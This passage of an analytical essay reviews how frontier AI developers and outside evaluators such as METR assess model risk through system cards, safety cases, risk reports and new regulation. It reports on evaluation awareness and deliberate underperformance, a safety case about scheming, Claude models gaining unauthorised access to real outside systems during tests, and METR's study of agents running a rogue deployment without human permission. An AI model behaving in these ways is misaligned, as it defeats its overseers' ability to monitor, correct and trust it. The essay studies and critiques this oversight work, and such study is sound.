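Developers now discuss the problem much more openly than they did in 2025. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes a section of its chapter on biological and other unconventional weapons to evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the model's card to explain which alignment tests it had built after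 training. This partly answers the suspicion that a model has been trained to pass its tests. OpenAI also wrote that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Admissions against interest

OpenAI's rating of Astra's hacking ability is the clearest sign that a developer's tests can produce an unwelcome result. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", a threshold in its own framework. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on recent tests and expert assessments. OpenAI confirmed the rating in the September card. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

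On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published independent support for the rating in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. But the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, so the test could separate a more dangerous model from a less dangerous one.

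A warning about a model's extraordinary power can also serve as an advertisement for it, which is a fair reason to discount the warning a little. But OpenAI also accepted real burdens. It restricted early access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, as it had announced before the release. It also paused internal work that did not meet its new security rules, and began monitoring all external use in which the model operated tools, at what it called "significant compute cost".

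The rating did not stop the release, which came 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI had made two separate judgments, that the model was dangerous and that its safeguards were good enough. The tests of hacking ability could evidently have gone either way. It is harder to tell whether the judgment about safeguards could have gone the other way, since OpenAI would not have published the card if it had found them inadequate. The institute's result does not help answer this, because the institute tested the models with their safeguards off.

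Developers have published other unflattering results. When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. Publishing these results is some evidence of openness, because Anthropic could have left the tests out. But a developer risks little by admitting a weakness if nobody thinks it should delay the release, and the admission can make the rest of the document more persuasive. OpenAI's admission that Astra had become harder to monitor is more informative, because the company relies on monitoring as a safeguard. OpenAI put that finding in the overview at the front of the card, where a busy reader would see it.

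### Thresholds, outsiders and corrections

The developers do better on some of the seven questions than most of the historical reviewers did. They publish thresholds before a model is ready, which none of the committees at Brookhaven or the FDA did. Google's framework also ends with a separate "risk acceptance determination", in which the company could in principle refuse to accept a risk, but this means little until it has done so.

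A close case is a better test. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its development work. Anthropic had changed its rule on automated research that summer, according to the August risk report. Mowshowitz reports that in November, just before the release of Mythos 5.2, METR, which had inside access to Anthropic, estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research about 1.9 times, possibly as much as three times. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold.

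Mowshowitz strongly objected to this decision. Anthropic and METR may not have been measuring exactly the same thing, and 1.9 is less than 2. But a conservative assumption matters most when an estimate is just below a limit and its range extends well above it. In 2025 Anthropic had strengthened its biology safeguards because it could not rule out danger. If it had applied the same standard to research speed, it would have counted the threshold as crossed.

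METR's involvement is a real check because it has no model to sell and can publish separately, but its contribution to the 5.2 card was limited. It reached its conclusions on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release, by testing an early version of the model from outside and relying on some information from Anthropic. METR considered the model a substantial step beyond Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research, but wasn't certain. The company had the right to edit the text, which METR disclosed at the top of its summary. That doesn't make the findings false, but readers can't see what the first draft contained.

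Corrections are the easiest to check, because developers now add dated logs to their cards. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions 19 days after release because it had found an error in the test setup. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had a more important mistake. Its summary rated the risk from misalignment "low", while the main text rated it "very low", and Anthropic changed the summary to match. The original summary had rated the risk higher than the main text did, the reverse of what happened with the 1975 reactor study. By September, Anthropic had raised the rating to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, whose summary also describes the company's biology judgment as held "with some uncertainty".

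This is much better than leaving an uncorrected report online for years, as Brookhaven did. But a log helps only people who come back to read it. A hospital that chose a model on release day because of its health scores would have had little reason to reopen the card three weeks later.

### Models without a card

The most dangerous models may have no public system card. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. According to Axios, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for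 internal use only.

OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

If the companies do hold these models back, they will have refused to release something they wanted to sell, and such refusals are what make a favourable card informative. Outsiders would still find the refusal hard to verify, since a company might also delay a model because it is expensive to run or unfinished. A delay followed by release under commercial pressure would be much weaker evidence.

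Anthropic's point about internal use also shows a gap in system cards. A model that writes a company's code and helps train its successor can do damage before any customer sees it. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards even for internal use of a model like Astra, and OpenAI described them in the card. But it published the card on the day of release, after its staff had been using the model for weeks.

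## Safety cases and risk reports for frontier AI

A system card reports many test results but often leaves readers to work out why those results mean the model is safe to release. A safety case has to set out that argument. Google DeepMind published one in 2025, and outsiders reviewed it the following year, mostly from public documents. Anthropic writes longer risk reports and shows METR some of the private evidence behind them. METR has also written its own assessment, covering four companies.

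### From a top claim to its evidence

A safety case breaks a top claim, such as "this model cannot cause severe harm in this setting", into parts narrow enough to support with evidence, as in the diagrams that Haddon-Cave warned about. A reviewer then looks for defeaters, or objections to the argument. A defeater may show that a claim is false, or only that the evidence doesn't support it, for example because the testers failed to draw out the model's best performance.

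DeepMind's case is about *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe an argument with this structure:

- **Top claim:** Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm by scheming.
- **First premise:** To cause such harm, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
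- **Second premise:** Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The top claim follows if both premises are true. DeepMind supported the first with published research and its own analysis of threats, and the second with tests on tasks that stand in for the real ones. The argument allows that the model's aims might be bad, a conservative assumption about something nobody can yet measure well, and tries to show that the model could not do severe harm anyway. This avoids having to prove that its aims are good, which would be much harder.

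A reader can put a rough limit on how much doubt the argument leaves:

P(argument fails) ≤ P(first premise false) + P(second premise false)

DeepMind's tests all address the second premise, and the reviewers found the first much weaker. If a reader has a 20% doubt about the first premise and a 5% doubt about the second, the total doubt could be as high as 25%, and perfect tests would reduce it only to 20%.

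### Four person-months of outside review

Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

The reviewers first found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms count as severe. Barrett and colleagues answered that, until society agrees, a developer has to state the scale of harm its case covers. They adopted their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

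DeepMind also gave no model of the system or its setting. It did not say whether the claim covered the language model alone or also the tools, memory and safeguards around it. The setting was "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Search and Android. Confidence that is adequate for deployment to a few teams might be far too low for deployment across the company.

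The reviewers' most important objection was to the first premise. DeepMind argued that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. It labelled the evidence for this "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found only a short paragraph, which they called "an intuitive analogy", asserting that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company.

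They offered two real outages as counter-examples, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes.

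Knight Capital's loss was too small to meet the reviewers' own definition of severe harm. Both outages were also accidents, whereas DeepMind was writing about deliberate action. But if an honest mistake can pass ordinary checks and cost more than $1 billion, severe harm doesn't require exceptional stealth. The CrowdStrike example therefore seriously weakens the premise, although it doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro would have caused anything similar.

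The reviewers also asked how long the case would stay valid. DeepMind relied on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are trying to improve because they make models more useful. Such a case therefore needs to describe what behaviour would invalidate it. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. If no decision depended on the case, its favourable conclusion is weaker evidence that DeepMind would have acted on an unfavourable one.

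They also had considerable praise for the case, finding the argument clear and the tests thoughtful, and commended DeepMind for releasing the tests publicly. The case was more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model about its structure, its reliance on tests and some of its own defeaters. This openness made the criticism possible, as it had when Kent read the Brookhaven report. A reader who only counted published faults would rank DeepMind's case below a document that gave outsiders nothing to check.

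The review has limits. Robin Bloomfield, one of its authors, helped develop the method it applies, and some of its complaints are about departures from that method's notation. Two reviewers also tried to calculate how strongly the evidence supported the claims, using a measure related to the likelihood ratio. The exercise helped them organise their thinking, but the results were not directly useful. Although the reviewers were specialists with months to spend and found the weak premise, they couldn't produce a dependable number for the strength of the whole argument.

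### What AI researchers left out of safety cases

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the method. In older industries, engineers start the case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until the system goes out of use. Much of the AI literature instead describes an argument that a developer makes at the end, once tests have failed to find a dangerous ability.

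They compare this with an aircraft engine. Engineers consider an engine safe because they made many careful decisions while designing it, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only part of the argument. An AI developer could similarly explain how it chose training data to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, or why it accepted a design whose reasoning is harder to read.

Feakins and colleagues also point to a published safety case sketch that places evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence is enough. Stein-Perlman noticed the same omission in system cards. Feakins and colleagues accept that the researchers' testing methods are rigorous and that nobody is trying to write a rubber stamp.

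Their best point is that AI researchers usually justify safety cases by the method's record in other industries, but that record supports using them for AI only if the important parts of the method carry over. Their engine comparison is less convincing, because engineers choose an engine's parts and know what each one does, while nobody designs a language model's abilities one by one. Safety cases for AI therefore have to rely more on testing, which is a good reason to worry about the quality of the tests.

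A complete safety case may also stop being evidence that anyone understands the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that writing a good case once demonstrated its authors' understanding. Faster release schedules and AI-generated documents weaken that inference. They propose that the person responsible for a decision should show that they can explain the argument, reason and predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They devised tests for this but haven't yet tried them on anyone.

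### Anthropic's pilot risk report

Anthropic published its first risk report in October 2025, partly as practice for a duty its own policy would impose once its models became more capable. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) say they avoided the term "safety case" because it might imply that they had achieved a level of risk fixed in advance, when they wanted to describe whatever level existed. Haddon-Cave proposed "Risk Cases" after the Nimrod accident for a related reason. But if a report sets no acceptance threshold, the project can't fail at any level of risk.

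The report considered whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were already in public use, might take harmful actions of their own that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. It rated the risk "very low, but not completely negligible".

Anthropic (2025) removed some text from the public version of its sabotage risk report to prevent misuse or protect commercial secrets, but showed METR the full text. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR also saw an internal critique and sample data from earlier tests. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, then sought interviews with employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had completed only one interview by publication,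 and found no substantial inconsistency in it.

The checklist did expose a mistake. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning a less faithful guide to what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer with only the published text, like DeepMind's reviewers, could not have discovered this.

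METR agreed that the risk was very low. An earlier draft of its review listed 23 problems, six of them significant. The final version listed 12, three of them significant, because Anthropic had dealt with many of the criticisms. METR still thought that Anthropic underestimated the effect of evaluation awareness on its alignment tests. It also wanted the company to identify which evidence was critical, so readers would know what could change the conclusion.

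### A survey of sixteen employees

In February 2026 Anthropic completed its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, which again rated the risk very low but not negligible. METR asked more than two dozen questions and rated each claim separately. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, METR agreed with the overall conclusion but found significant problems in the reasoning for three of the four main supporting claims. It was uncertain about one of them, the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

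One major objection was again evaluation awareness, and the other was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR admitted that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model.

To limit the model's abilities, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic used the survey again in its February 2026 Risk Report, to argue that the model was not close to automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, examined the survey in detail:

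- The least alarming answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 49% would have chosen the same answer.
- The survey's title and opening told employees that it would help to rule a higher risk level in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Five of the 16 first gave a more alarming answer. Three thought a replacement likely, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic followed up with these five.
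- Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question.

The selective follow-up is the most instructive fault. Asking people to reconsider is reasonable if they may have misunderstood a question, but some of the 11 who gave reassuring answers could have misunderstood it too. If a company checks only the alarming answers, the count can only become more reassuring. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five. People who sincerely expected a reassuring result could easily have followed up this selectively.

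METR also objected to the argument itself, because AI could speed up research dangerously before automating all of it. Humans might still choose the overall direction while models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis.

METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was "inadequate to establish" that the risk was very low, and it would probably have disagreed with the company if it had relied on that evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests, and months of public use with no credible reports of automated research, suggested that the risk was very low. METR was unusually clear in distinguishing Anthropic's conclusion, which was probably true, from the company's argument for it, which was unsound.

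### Why METR reviewed each report twice

METR's comments changed the documents it was reviewing. For its March review, METR received Anthropic's report on 11 February and sent back draft criticisms on 25 February. Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March, and the revisions removed two significant problems and six minor ones from METR's list. METR published a review of each version. In May it published one review of the existing report and another that took into account the corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

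METR (2026) advised readers in March to use the review of the original version, and repeated the advice in May (METR, 2026). This seems right, because the original shows what Anthropic's own process produced and so is the better guide to reports that METR never sees. If METR had reviewed only the corrected version in May, its main findings would not have included the miscounted survey answer.

Anthropic had the power to veto both reviews but did not use it, and METR made only one small change, to protect confidential information about training. Anthropic also let METR tell the public throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if one had failed to appear. This comes close to Milgrom's condition that concealment must be detectable, and it makes the veto power less damaging.

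### The August 2026 report

In August Anthropic published a 186-page report on the state of its models as of 15 July. It raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its use of filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons. This was a damaging admission about safeguards that Anthropic had introduced in May 2025.

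Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had expected little from such reports but now welcomed them, because Anthropic was revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. He goes through the misalignment argument claim by claim. Anthropic separates known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects a model broadly, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. The risk from each is

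probability × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents

and the total is the sum of the three. As Mowshowitz points out, the formula is true by definition, so everything depends on the estimates that go into it.

He objects most convincingly to the treatment of unknown, broad misalignment. Anthropic judged such misalignment very unlikely and thought safeguards were somewhat likely to prevent the harm. But if a model had a serious fault that Anthropic's tests had missed, the reason they missed it might also weaken the safeguards. Suppose the chance of such a fault is 1%, and safeguards normally let through 10% of the harm. The expected harm is then 0.1% of the full catastrophe. If the safeguards let through 80% in exactly the cases that the tests miss, the expected harm rises to 0.8%. The reactor study underestimated common-cause failures in a similar way.

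By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's claims together implied a very low risk, but it rated the risk "low" because it had become less certain. Anthropic also included a review of the argument by its own model, Claude. Claude's criticism can be useful, and the review raised one of Mowshowitz's own concerns, but its approval would be poor evidence because a misaligned model might approve too.

Anthropic soon learned that its own searches could miss serious incidents. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling material for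 METR, it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained the fourth case. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The fourth case dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. In its March review, METR had drawn some reassurance from the weeks of public use without a major incident. The January case happened in testing, so it doesn't contradict METR, but it shows that a lack of known incidents is less reassuring if nobody has searched thoroughly for them.

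Outside review of the August report came slowly. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an external review but had not when Mowshowitz wrote. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published a fairly brief review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company again had a veto.

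METR had much greater access when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement matters more than a complaint about a survey, because a warning threshold is supposed to prompt action before the danger becomes serious. METR published its finding sixteen weeks after the date it concerned and four days before Anthropic released its next major model.

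### Closer access and its price

The greater access followed an agreement announced on 15 October. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to its employees'. 春夏冬 (2026) reported on the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun that the team had six members, with company hardware and workspace, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

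Anthropic can still remove confidential material. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of it. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it harder to substitute anyone else's judgment for METR's.

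*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and too many personal connections to the industry, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

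The criticism of METR's authority seems correct. METR can report that a threshold may have been crossed, but it can't delay a model. The charge that it lacks independence is harder to assess from its verdicts. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026. The open inquiry in the earlier example reported "safe" 87.5% of the time, so its chance of doing so four times in a row is

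0.875⁴ ≈ 59%

A reviewer who always agreed would be only about 1.7 times as likely to produce this record. METR's criticisms are more informative, because a reviewer determined to please Anthropic would be very unlikely to write that the company's evidence failed to support its conclusion.

### An assessment written by the outsider

In its reviews, METR responds to an argument that Anthropic has chosen, but it chose the question itself for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. METR asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and information about how the company used and monitored them.

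METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against attempts to stop it. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026. This conclusion is less reassuring than a rating of "very low", and later evidence could contradict the prediction about robustness.

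The companies could not veto the public report, but they could remove or anonymise their own confidential information, and any of them could withdraw silently before approving its release. METR also acknowledged that it needs good relations with the companies. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, discouraged comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

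Letting companies leave silently is a serious weakness. If a fifth company had joined and then left because the findings looked bad, readers would not know. In this respect the arrangement was worse than Anthropic's veto, because METR had been free to announce its reviews of Anthropic in advance. A reader commented below METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR did at least disclose these limits where readers of the summary would find them.

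### The three arrangements compared

The table applies the seven questions to DeepMind's case and its review, to Anthropic's reports with METR's reviews, and to METR's assessment of the four companies.

| Question | DeepMind's case, reviewed from outside | Anthropic's reports, reviewed by METR | METR's own assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it have ended in "no"? | Unclear, as no known decision depended on it | Partly. Anthropic raised its rating | Yes, but METR could not stop anything |
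| Threshold first? | No. "Severe harm" had no definition | Partly. Anthropic later rewrote some thresholds | No |
| Unknowns toward danger? | Yes for the model's aims, no for human oversight | Partly | Partly |
| What would overturn it? | Partly. It lists some defeaters but no expiry | Partly. METR wanted more testable claims | Partly. It predicts growing risk |
| Doubts in the summary? | The top claim is broader than the argument | Mostly | Yes |
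| Stake and outside checks? | Developer wrote it, and anyone could check the public text | Developer wrote it, and METR saw private evidence | No product to sell, but close ties to the companies |
| Corrections reached deciders? | Unclear | Yes for the text, but after release | Partly. Companies saw a draft a week early |

No arrangement is best in every respect. Public review lets anyone object, but mistakes inside the company stay hidden. With its access to Anthropic, METR found such mistakes, including the wrong answer about training, but most readers cannot repeat its work. When METR writes the assessment, the company no longer chooses which risks to discuss but still decides whether to take part.

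The three arrangements would work better together. An outsider could choose the question and publish an argument as explicit as DeepMind's, with enough private access to test its premises. METR's work at Anthropic since October is moving in that direction. None of the three yet has a separate body that can refuse permission, which the Nimrod team also lacked.

### What the rules require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. Unlike DeepMind's case, the law defines catastrophic risk partly by scale, as a danger of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,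 or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives readers some of the protection against misreporting that Milgrom's model assumes. But the law doesn't require an outside audit, and a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing this.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks for more. Developers can sign it voluntarily as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must set criteria for acceptable risk, explain to the EU's AI Office why each model meets them, and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These duties closely match the questions about thresholds and about what would overturn a conclusion. The code also generally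 calls for independent outside evaluation, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator. Regulators receive the full report, but the public may see only a summary.

Anthropic and other companies pledged in the White House accord of September 2026 to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The commitment is voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work a month before they have a standard to apply.
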